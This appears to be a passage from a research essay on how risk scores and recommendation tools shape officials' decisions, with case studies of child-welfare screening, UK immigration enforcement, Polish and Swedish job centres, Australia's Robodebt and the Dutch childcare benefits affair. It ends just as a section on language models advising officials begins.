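The workers' decisions were more equal than the tool's would have been, but no more equal than their own had been before. Comparing the bottom two rows shows that human review reduced a disparity, but an agency that wants to know the tool's effect needs to compare the top two, which show no change. Fogliato and colleagues also found that workers responded to scores in much the same way whatever the child's race. The gap came from other things they took into account.

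Other researchers interviewed Allegheny's hotline workers and observed them at work. The workers' reliance on the score depended on what they knew about a case beyond the model's data, what they believed the tool could and couldn't do, and pressure from the organisation. As in Douglas County, they had to learn the tool's limits largely from experience, by comparing scores with what they knew of the families. This requires judging a family independently of the score.

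De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that people hired after the tool arrived might not catch wrong scores as well as the workers who had learned to screen reports without it. Child-welfare caseworkers in the United States have less than two years' experience in their posts on average, according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*. If Allegheny's hotline is typical, within a few years most of its staff would never have worked without the score. An agency can therefore lose skill through turnover even if no individual worker does.

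### Is ranking families itself the change?

Workers in Douglas County disputed scores, those in Allegheny corrected them, and those in the large Colorado county did not investigate more high-scoring children. These findings count against a simple version of premise 2, in which officials defer to the score. The workers also judged the tool by their own standards, the reverse of what premise 4 predicts. When one Douglas County team discussed a family in which a child had died, a worker said that if the score wasn't high, there was a problem with the tool.

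Workers may reject a particular score while accepting that families belong on a scale from 1 to 20. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the risk-scoring tool in Douglas County. Teams made a game of guessing a family's score before looking it up. In one exchange, the guesses were 8 and 15, and a worker asked whether the family had a history. Workers used the scale even for reports that arrived after five in the afternoon, which the tool couldn't score, by speculating about what those families would have scored.

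That might matter because the law requires workers to decide whether an allegation, if true, amounts to abuse or neglect, while a ranking compares the family with other families. A worker who gradually began to make that comparison instead of applying the legal test might investigate a poor family with a long record for something she would overlook in a family without one, even if she disagreed with half the scores she saw.

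However, agencies with more reports than investigators were already ranking families informally. Workers talked about "high-risk" homes long before anyone built a model, and a numerical scale may only reveal a comparison they used to make silently. Guessing a score for fun is also very different from using it to make a decision. In the recordings, the teams argued mostly about injuries, custody and whether a parent was still drinking.

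One finding from Allegheny fits the subtler version. After the tool arrived, workers assigned for investigation 77 per cent of the reports that the model placed in the flagged category, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent. The fault had removed the flag from about two-thirds of the reports that should have had it, yet workers assigned those reports for investigation as often as the reports that showed a flag. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in general, and they cite Green and Chen's experiment in support. But most of the reports without a flag still had fairly high scores, and workers may simply have responded to the scores.

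Neither Colorado study was designed to detect a slow change in how workers treat the scores. The Douglas County recordings come from the tool's early days, before the pandemic moved the meetings online, and the county has since updated the model. A worker who dismisses a score of 19 in the first months might think differently after seeing a thousand scores, or might ignore them altogether. The workers also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful to give reasons of their own.

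Grimon and Mills looked for change over time. If workers had learned something from the score that they could apply without it, the children whose scores they couldn't see would have benefited too, and the difference between the groups should have shrunk. They split the trial into three periods and found no sign of this, but each comparison used only a third of the children and was therefore much less precise. As in the Dane County trial, the same people handled both groups of cases, so the test would miss a habit such as accepting the scale.

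Detecting such a habit would require comparing offices. Eiermann (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, using records from 121 counties in eight states. He found that adopting predictive tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 per cent, with the decrease concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. But confirmation is an official's judgement, so fewer confirmations could mean that fewer children were harmed or that investigators had begun to require stronger evidence.

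To separate those possibilities, researchers would need the same kind of long comparison as for judges, with some counties adopting a score years before others. Every year, they could give all the workers the same invented reports, without scores, and ask how risky each child seemed and whether the allegation met the legal threshold. If workers who had used the scale for years began to investigate families with long histories for allegations that they agreed were below the threshold, the ranking would have changed their standard. Researchers would need to analyze new workers separately, since they might learn the scale from colleagues without changing an earlier view.

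## Recommendation tools in UK immigration enforcement and Polish job centres

An Allegheny call worker who wants to screen out a flagged report needs a supervisor's approval, so disagreeing with the tool takes more work than agreeing. Small differences in effort can change what officials do without changing what they believe or value. The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, built such differences into a tool that recommends migrants for enforcement action.

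### How the Home Office's tool works

The tool is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. Much of what the public knows about it comes from heavily redacted manuals and assessments that the Home Office released under freedom of information law. The campaign group Privacy International analysed them in a legal complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*.

IPIC applies "business rules" to records of people whom the Home Office could detain or remove. The records include nationality, criminal history, past detention, markers of poor health and data from electronic tags. Each rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions, and the tool doesn't use machine learning. The Home Office tested three of these rules in a 2016 pilot and has since added others. They cover preparations for removal, failed applications to the settlement scheme for EU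 citizens, and the search for people who have lost contact with the authorities. One set identifies people to refer to other public bodies, which may then charge them for health care or stop their benefits.

A manager sets up a work group for one kind of action and assigns caseworkers to it. In some versions, staff can also filter the list by age or nationality, a feature that the Home Office's equality assessment links to filling charter flights. The caseworker opens a case, sees tabs on matters such as family, vulnerability and barriers to removal, and accepts or rejects the recommendation or, in most versions, puts it on hold.

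The order of the list is a policy choice that caseworkers don't check in their reviews. A caseworker who carefully examines every recommendation can catch people whom IPIC listed by mistake, but won't notice that the filter put one nationality ahead of another.

A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, narrowed the choice further. It advised on people whom the Home Office tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. According to Privacy International, it could recommend keeping the ankle tag or switching to a handheld fingerprint scanner, but not ending the tracking. A caseworker who rejected one option would naturally think of the other. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved work. Privacy International doubts this, because a Home Office letter of May 2024 mentions a recommendation from a support tool.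 The date of the review is redacted in the public version, so the review may have taken place before the tool was dropped.

### The Home Office's defence and the complaint

Privacy International asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, to order fuller disclosure from the Home Office. In its response, recorded in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a person reviews them, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It says it encourages staff to reject any action they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because somebody still has to enter the action in the main casework system. The department also denies using IPIC to decide applications, removal directions or bail.

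Privacy International concedes that the denial may be strictly true, but argues that the recommendations lead to such decisions later. The Home Office once told the immigration inspectorate that IPIC's actions included "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they sign in at a reporting centre.

The ICO accepted the department's account and allowed it to withhold the remaining passages. That ruling concerned freedom of information and didn't settle whether IPIC complies with data protection law. Privacy International raised that question in its complaint of 18 August 2025, which argues, among other things, that human involvement may sometimes be too slight to meet the law's requirements.

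Privacy International wants an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office processing personal data with the two tools, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Despite its headline, the article quotes no confirmation from the regulator that it is investigating. On 30 May 2026, Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still recorded no decision.

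In February 2026 the ICO began sorting complaints by how much harm the alleged practice does. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* expect it to file many complaints without investigating them. The ICO has also reprimanded the Home Office over inaccurate personal information at the border, but that reprimand, described in the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, concerns a different system called Helios.

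### What the screens encourage

Privacy International found that caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. It also found that in four of the six sets of rules, caseworkers have 5 days to change an acceptance but 20 days to change a rejection. Under the rules for failed EU settlement cases, they can change either decision until the next weekly batch arrives.

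Under the manual for referrals to other public bodies, managers should alert the team behind the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected", though the manual gives no threshold.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* asks what will stop officials with a backlog from approving recommendations without thought, when rejecting them takes more work. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for some of the migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The screens are designed to work this way, so a missing reason shows that the decision was poorly recorded but doesn't show that nobody thought about it.

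The Home Office also collects reasons so that it can find faults in the rules or the data. This is sensible, because a run of rejections could well mean that a rule is picking the wrong people. Managers of the referral cases must also check samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

Rejecting a recommendation isn't always slower than accepting it. In most versions, the caseworker rejects it by picking a reason from a menu, which takes seconds. Rejecting a removal recommendation also means updating other databases so that IPIC doesn't suggest the same person again. But accepting a recommendation for digital reporting, which lets people on bail check in online, requires the caseworker to set that person up on the system. Like the documentation for fairness toolkits, the manuals describe how the designers want people to use the tool, but they don't record how people actually use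 it.

### The cost of disagreeing

A simple model shows how much a required explanation could matter. Suppose a caseworker wants only to save time. Wrongly accepting a recommendation costs 30 minutes later, when somebody has to undo the action, and wrongly rejecting one also costs 30 minutes, when the case comes back. Let *e* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong and *k* the minutes it takes to explain a rejection. Accepting then costs 30 × *e* minutes on average, while rejecting costs 30 × (1 − *e*) + *k*. Rejecting is cheaper when

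*e* > 0.5 + *k*/60

If the caseworker doesn't have to explain rejections, they reject any recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. At a 55 per cent chance of error, accepting loses 16.5 minutes on average and rejecting loses 13.5. Requiring a six-minute explanation raises the average loss from rejecting to 19.5 minutes, so the caseworker accepts a recommendation that is probably wrong.

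Now suppose the caseworker reviews 100 recommendations and puts the chance of error at 10 per cent for 70 of them, 55 per cent for 12, 65 per cent for 10 and 80 per cent for 8:

| Time to explain a rejection | Rejects when the chance of error is above | Recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30 |
| 6 minutes | 60% | 18 |
| 12 minutes | 70% | 8 |

The caseworker's estimates and the weight they give to each kind of mistake are the same in every row; only their conduct changes. An agency that saw rejections fall from 30 to 8 might wrongly conclude that its staff had come to trust the tool or had stopped caring about wrongful detention.

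The size of the effect depends on figures that aren't in the manuals. Picking a reason from a menu in 15 seconds would raise the threshold by less than half a percentage point. For the rule to matter much, rejecting would have to involve more than that, such as gathering evidence or answering a manager who thinks the rejection rate is too high. If accepting also takes six minutes of extra work, that offsets a six-minute explanation for rejecting, and the threshold returns to 50 per cent.

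The model also leaves out the effect of a mistake on the migrant. An official who strongly wants to avoid detaining someone by mistake might treat a wrong acceptance as a loss of 120 minutes rather than 30. That official would reject a recommendation once its chance of error reached 20 per cent, or 28 per cent if rejecting it required a twelve-minute explanation. The explanation raises the threshold by 8 points instead of 20, so it affects conscientious officials less.

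The longer period for changing a rejection could even make officials more willing to reject. If they can undo half of their wrong rejections without losing time, they lose 15 minutes on average for each wrong rejection. With a six-minute explanation, the threshold above which rejecting saves time is then about 47 per cent, lower than with no explanation and no second chance. But a longer period also gives a manager more time to turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the two effects could offset each other.

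When having to give an explanation discourages rejections, the people who maintain the tool also get less information. In the example, a six-minute explanation turns 12 doubtful cases into ordinary acceptances, so the developers receive 18 reasons for rejection instead of 30 and may conclude that the rules are working well. They would then judge the tool by a record that the tool had distorted, much as in the fourth step of the argument, although nobody's values had changed.

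### Profiling in Polish job centres

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The answers were supposed to measure how far a person was from finding work and how ready they were to take it. Each profile gave access to different services, and people in the third were offered few. Clerks could change the result, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The government ended the scheme in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

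Such a low figure may reflect the setting in which clerks work as well as automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated too much on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on a system, and neglected the setting. Her study of the Polish algorithm used several research methods and identified four types of factor that shape how clerks supervise it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

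Each of these could lead a clerk to leave a profile unchanged even though she disagrees with it. Marta, an invented clerk, interviews a man whom the program has placed in the third profile, and she thinks he belongs in the second. The policy may allow changes only for reasons that don't fit his case. Her office may have 20 people waiting and a manager who questions every change. She may see her job as processing registrations rather than counselling people and defending her own judgement. Or the software may show her only the final profile, so she can't tell which answer put him there.

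The remedy depends on which of these stops the clerk from changing a profile. Training her to resist automation bias wouldn't shorten the queue, and a shorter queue wouldn't help if the policy forbids the change. An agency could learn more by altering one condition at a time. For example, if clerks given twice as long for each interview change more profiles, lack of time was part of the problem.

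### Swedish caseworkers who disagree

Sweden's employment service also asks caseworkers for a reason when they depart from certain recommendations, yet they disagree with its algorithm often enough to affect who finds work. The algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of getting a job and recommends either an independent search or a support programme, which can range from coaching to vocational training. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) used records from 2022 to compare the caseworkers' choices with what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm.

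Comparing caseworkers' results is usually unfair because some caseworkers get harder cases. Here, jobseekers chose a time for their first meeting, and the service then assigned caseworkers to meetings almost at random. Differences in results therefore mostly reflect the caseworkers' own choices.

Rambjer first asked whether programme places went to the people least likely to find work without help. Suppose two caseworkers each have 100 similar jobseekers and leave 60 of them to search alone. If 36 of the first caseworker's 60 find jobs and 33 of the second's do, then by her measure the first has done better at saving programme places for people who needed them.

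By this measure, caseworkers' discretion made outcomes worse. The employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers outperformed it. Departing from its advice also reduced employment among jobseekers as a whole.

Poor forecasting doesn't seem to explain all of this. When caseworkers sent someone to search alone and gave good job prospects as their reason, they did better than chance. Rambjer concludes that they were probably also pursuing other aims. That would be reasonable, because the people with the worst job prospects may not gain the most from help.

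Caseworkers who did worse than the algorithm at targeting need had higher employment rates among the people they sent to programmes. This does not show that they were choosing people who would benefit, because they may have sent people who would have found jobs anyway.

The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their job prospects as a group warranted, and the caseworkers corrected for this by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to the programmes. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and stayed the same among immigrants. A reviewer who checked only whether the caseworkers had reduced the bias would miss the fall in employment.

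These results count against a strong version of premise 2. The caseworkers used the algorithm as part of their normal work and had to justify some of their disagreements with it, but they seem to have kept their own aims. The results also count against the idea that more disagreement means better oversight. Rambjer mentions an earlier randomised pilot of a similar tool in which caseworkers mostly ignored the advice, and employment was no different than in a group without the tool.

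### What an override rate can show

An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that officials override. Agencies can calculate it cheaply. IPIC, for example, can generate reports on all activity over a chosen period. But a rate near zero could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Two invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations, have the same rate:

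| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 18 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 90% | 9% |

Officials in Office A are doing their job well, while those in Office B let through 182 mistakes. Poland's override rate of less than 1 per cent could come from either kind of office. A higher rate is just as hard to interpret, as the Swedish case shows, because officials can override advice that was better than their own judgement.

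To tell the offices apart, somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted recommendations would contain about 19 mistakes in Office B and probably none in Office A. According to a 2021 inspection report that Privacy International cites, the unit that handles IPIC's referrals ran a similar check, reviewing 100 cases a month to see whether staff had applied the business rules correctly. But a correctly applied rule can still select the wrong people, so the checkers also need to ask whether the action was right for the person. Seeing IPIC's recommendation and the caseworker's choice may influence their answer.

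Even with a perfect sample, judging whether the tool helps requires knowing how many mistakes staff make without it. Office B's staff might have made 300 mistakes per 1,000 cases without the tool, in which case it has improved their decisions despite their inattention.

### When a routine becomes a norm

In the cost model, the caseworker would go back to rejecting 30 recommendations as soon as the Home Office stopped asking for reasons. If the caseworker still rejected only 18, accepting recommendations would have become a habit. It would become a norm if the whole office came to believe that competent colleagues accept recommendations and that rejecting one needs an excuse. A good test would be to look at new recruits who had never had to explain a rejection. If they also rejected only 18, they would probably have learned this from their colleagues.

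*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes one explanation of how this might begin. It describes how discretion can turn into ratification, where officials keep the formal power to decide but mostly confirm the system's advice. The researchers had four language models play welfare officials and did not observe real ones. A separate mathematical model tracked how the simulated officials divided their attention and how their trust in the advice changed.

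The simulated officials made 16,070 decisions. When they saw the recommendation before forming their own view, they corrected a smaller share of errors in routine cases, by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the language model. More accurate advice on routine cases also made them rely on it more in unusual ones, but only when the advice came first. After 50 good recommendations about ordinary wage earners, an official might stop checking and accept a bad one about a courier with irregular income.

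The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on people and warn that the numbers don't estimate human behaviour. Language models may defer to advice more or less readily than a caseworker would, and the changes in trust depend partly on the equations the researchers chose. The trial in the large Colorado county is another reason for caution, because its teams heard the score first and still seem to have made better choices with it.

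Evidence on real people over several years is mixed. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old release rates, so the older norm survived. The drop in code review at the software company looks more like ratification, but the reviewers might become careful again if their workload shrank. Neither case shows whether behaviour persists after the pressure that caused it ends.

The Home Office may already hold the records for a better study. It keeps IPIC recommendations for at least five years, along with whether staff accepted or rejected each one and the date when that status changed. Researchers with access could follow the same caseworkers over time to see whether they come to reject fewer recommendations of similar quality. They could also check whether the Home Office had added or removed a requirement to explain rejections in any version of the tool. If rejections fell when the requirement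 was introduced and recovered when it was removed, the extra effort of disagreeing would explain the change. If they stayed low after its removal, even among staff who joined later, accepting recommendations would have become a norm.

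## Robodebt and the agency that relied on it

At the Home Office, an official still has to accept or reject each recommendation. Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to do without that official in most cases. From July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, the Department of Human Services compared people's past benefit claims with tax records and demanded money back when the two didn't match. The software followed fixed rules that anyone could check with a calculator. Robodebt therefore shows more about how a tool affects an organisation, including managers who never opened a claimant's file, than about how it affects the person using it.

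A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released a chapter-by-chapter summary that government officials wrote for their colleagues.

### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole financial year. The software divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered, a method called income averaging.

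Suppose Liam earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so he appears to have had undeclared income while on benefits. Under simplified benefit rules, the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, so someone earning A$1,000 would receive A$100. Liam owes nothing, but the software calculates that the department overpaid him by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, and may add a 10 per cent penalty.

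Grace earns A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits all year, but declares only A$600 of it. The department overpays her by A$200 a fortnight, which also comes to A$5,200 over 26 fortnights. Averaging gets her debt right because her income is steady. Her tax record shows the same A$26,000 as Liam's, so the department can't tell the two cases apart from the annual total, but it could by calling Liam's employer.

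Many claimants are more like Liam. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings over a tax year, because the tax year doesn't match the academic year. The department had evidence of the problem before launch. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The official summary doesn't give the size of the differences, some of which may have been small.

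### What replaced the manual checks

The department had matched its records with tax data for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, it could turn a mismatch into a debt without investigating.

| | Earlier manual checks | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, chosen as the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years in the first plan |
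| Who had to establish the facts | A compliance officer, who could demand records from employers | The claimant |
| Use of averaging | Seldom, and often with the claimant's agreement | Automatic if the claimant gave no acceptable alternative |
| Contact with staff | An officer read the file and contacted the claimant | Online wherever possible |

Claimants had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department's letters deliberately omitted the compliance division's telephone number, and managers told compliance officers to send people to the website. Some claimants logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

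In pilots in 2015, about 60 per cent of people didn't respond, far more than the department had assumed. Some had probably moved house since they last claimed. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

### The figures managers watched

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Cabinet proposal predicted gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each, before anyone had checked whether the people under review owed anything. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, the reviews would have taken more than 43 years, so the forecast depended on staff not checking most cases by hand.

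In public, the department defended the scheme with a different figure, the roughly 80 per cent of letters sent in the second half of 2016 that had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20 per cent error rate, but that understated the errors, because the 80 per cent included false debts produced by averaging. If 100 people receive letters, 60 never reply, and the software raises a debt against each of those 60, the department can report a success rate of at least 60 per cent even if none of them owes anything.

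A count of debts that staff had confirmed from payslips would have been more informative, but the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot results for the secretary, the department's top official, and then decided not to send it.

### Warnings from lawyers and staff

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services removed explicit references to averaging from its later drafts. Its brief to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, but didn't make it obvious that averaging was the reason. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved that March said legislation was unnecessary and falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed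 income.

In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme. Social Services gave him new legal advice that defended averaging as a "last resort" without citing any statute or case. It withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it, then falsely told him that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system's rules reflected the legislation, and ministers then cited his report against their critics.

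Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals had also begun to overturn debts, finding that averaging couldn't prove them. Human Services followed their orders in those cases but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a private law firm told Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government gave way only after two claimants had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised against averaging in September 2019.

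Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisor in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to check a debt. She took her concerns to more senior managers and, in January 2017, to the secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor believed that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*.

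The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. It found that neither department had substantively reviewed the whole scheme in response to those deaths.

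The Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times (Wong, 2024, *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) considered six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services when Cabinet approved the scheme. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

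### Which came first, the outlook or the tool?

Perhaps ministers and managers already wanted savings and distrusted claimants, and Robodebt simply resulted from that outlook. The order of events supports this. A Human Services minute proposed wider use of averaging in June 2014, when managers were pressing the compliance branch to do more checks and the government regarded social security as a reliable source of savings. In January 2015 Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission concluded that the proposal matched the minister's agenda exactly. The misleading Cabinet paper also came months before the scheme raised its first debt, so experience of running the scheme could not have influenced it.

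The tool's output and targets may also have made this outlook normal and hard to question. Some of the evidence for this also predates Robodebt. The older data-matching system had flagged hundreds of thousands of mismatches a year, and planners seem to have assumed that these were debts awaiting collection. They overlooked that manual reviews had probably already found most of the money. Two officials who developed the Robodebt proposal told the Royal Commission that they saw no conflict with the law, partly because the department had "always" used averaging to calculate debts. The department had used it rarely, and usually with supporting evidence, but the method was familiar enough that using it without other evidence didn't seem like a big step to them.

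After Cabinet approved the scheme, the savings forecast became a commitment. In 2014 the department could have abandoned averaging as just an idea, but by 2016 doing so would have left a hole in the budget. The official summary of the Royal Commission's report says that the focus on savings and on fulfilling promises meant that stopping was never an option. A tool can change what an organisation values in this way without first changing anyone's private opinions. The tool makes a large saving look possible, the saving becomes a target, and managers then weigh every legal doubt against that target. In the terms used for the bail judge, Human Services had put itself in a position where missing a real debt did it serious harm, while raising a false one did it almost none and even improved its figures.

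People who arrived later offer a rough test of whether insiders had stopped questioning the scheme. Renée Leon, who succeeded Campbell as secretary in September 2017, asked "Did we make an error?" when she learned of a critical tribunal decision. She said that she later asked the chief counsel more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and was told that it was. Leon had not helped to design the scheme, so her questions fit the idea that insiders had grown used to it. But the Public Service Commission also named her in its report on breaches of the code. Another newcomer, the minister Michael Keenan, approved a plan to stop some debtors from leaving the country and commented, "We can go harder with this measure."

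The concealment is evidence against a deep change in values. Officials who had come to believe that averaging was lawful would have had little reason to keep the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission inferred that Wilson withheld it because she worried about what the Ombudsman might learn. By contrast, the Public Service Commission's inquiry concluded that some officials "lost their objectivity" in pursuit of an operational goal, as quoted in The New Daily (2024). Both accounts may be right about different people. Taylor worked with the scheme's output and kept her standards, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 2.

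The documents support the first explanation for how Robodebt began, and a mixture of the two for why it lasted. They can't show how much the targets added to the pressure ministers were already applying. To estimate that, researchers would need a similar agency with the same ministers and the same general demand for savings, but no forecast built on averaging.

The case also shows that oversight can fail even if the overseer's standards have not changed. The Ombudsman asked the right question about the law but relied for the answer on departments that had an interest in continuing the scheme.

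### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input was unlawful and discriminatory. Amsterdam's officials hoped to avoid repeating this affair with Smart Check.

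The tax authority used the model to help choose whom to check, but the consequences were severe because of the law and how it was interpreted. Suppose a mother receives €10,000 towards childcare that costs €12,000, but has proof of paying only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. For years the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back in such cases, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that approach until 2019. Many families also came under suspicion without the model being used, because investigators treated all the clients of a suspect childcare agency as possible fraudsters. As in Australia, a lawyer inside the organisation objected. Sandra Palmen wrote in 2017 that the tax authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow her advice.

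In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") found that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all played a part in violating basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again blamed all three branches of the state. These findings support the view that a harsh outlook preceded the model, since politicians were already demanding tougher action on fraud when it was introduced, and the all-or-nothing rule didn't depend on software. The model may still have made suspicion of foreign nationals seem objective to the staff who handled its selections, but showing this would require evidence of how they judged the same files without a score.

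### Australian reforms since the inquiry

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to have decisions reviewed, plain explanations and rules that outside experts could inspect. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. The commission recommended that budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, that agencies document the assumptions behind their savings estimates, and that managers consult frontline staff. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

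Reform of the general framework has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department (2024) found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. Its public consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In October 2025, the Information Commissioner's office reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so (IDM, *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*).

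The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) now gives officials who prepare new laws a firmer rule that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes administrative decisions under legislation. This should help when a department asks for a new law, but Robodebt's planners avoided asking for one.

The government has continued to automate. In November 2025 it made an assessment tool mandatory for aged care. Human assessors collect the information, the tool sets the level of funding, and the assessors can't override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Some people whose health had worsened were classified as needing less support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating complaints. The Senate passed a bill to make such tools support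 the assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported in July 2026.

The government also introduced a bill to let computers make "evaluative determinations", including exercises of discretion, in the national disability insurance scheme. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that the bill had passed.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that goes in the opposite direction. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that it would carry out the two recommendations on automated decisions. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. An article on Kate Chaney's site (2026) acknowledges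 that the government is unlikely to support the bill because the government is preparing its own safeguards.

In late 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research organisation, warned in its report *Computer Says No* that Australia could repeat Robodebt. It called for compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent regulator with power to investigate them. According to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026), Chaney's bill was still before the House of Representatives, and the government had not said when it would publish a draft of its own framework.

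## Language models as advisers to officials

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gives officials written text, whereas Robodebt gave them a debt figure and most of the other systems gave them a score, a flag or a recommendation. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing to predict how a text continues, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An official can ask it what a rule means, whether a claimant's excuse is reasonable or how to word a refusal.

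Suppose Ruth, a caseworker, must decide whether to cut a mother's benefit because she returned a form two weeks late. A risk score might put the chance that the mother is hiding income at 20 per cent. A language model could write that the mother had clear notice, and that fairness to everyone who met the deadline calls for a penalty. From the same file, it could write that she was in hospital for part of the time, and that a penalty would fall mainly on her two children. Both arguments may be accurate, but they select different facts and give weight to different concerns. Ruth may also paste one of them into her decision letter, and the official reasons would then be ones she hadn't thought of herself.

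Advice like this can change how often Ruth gets the facts or the rules right, which is an accuracy effect. It can also have a value effect, which is a change in her decision weights, such as how much hardship matters relative to consistency. Researchers have measured accuracy effects among caseworkers. The evidence for value effects comes from members of the public, and most of it does not separate values from beliefs.

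### Political leanings of different developers' models

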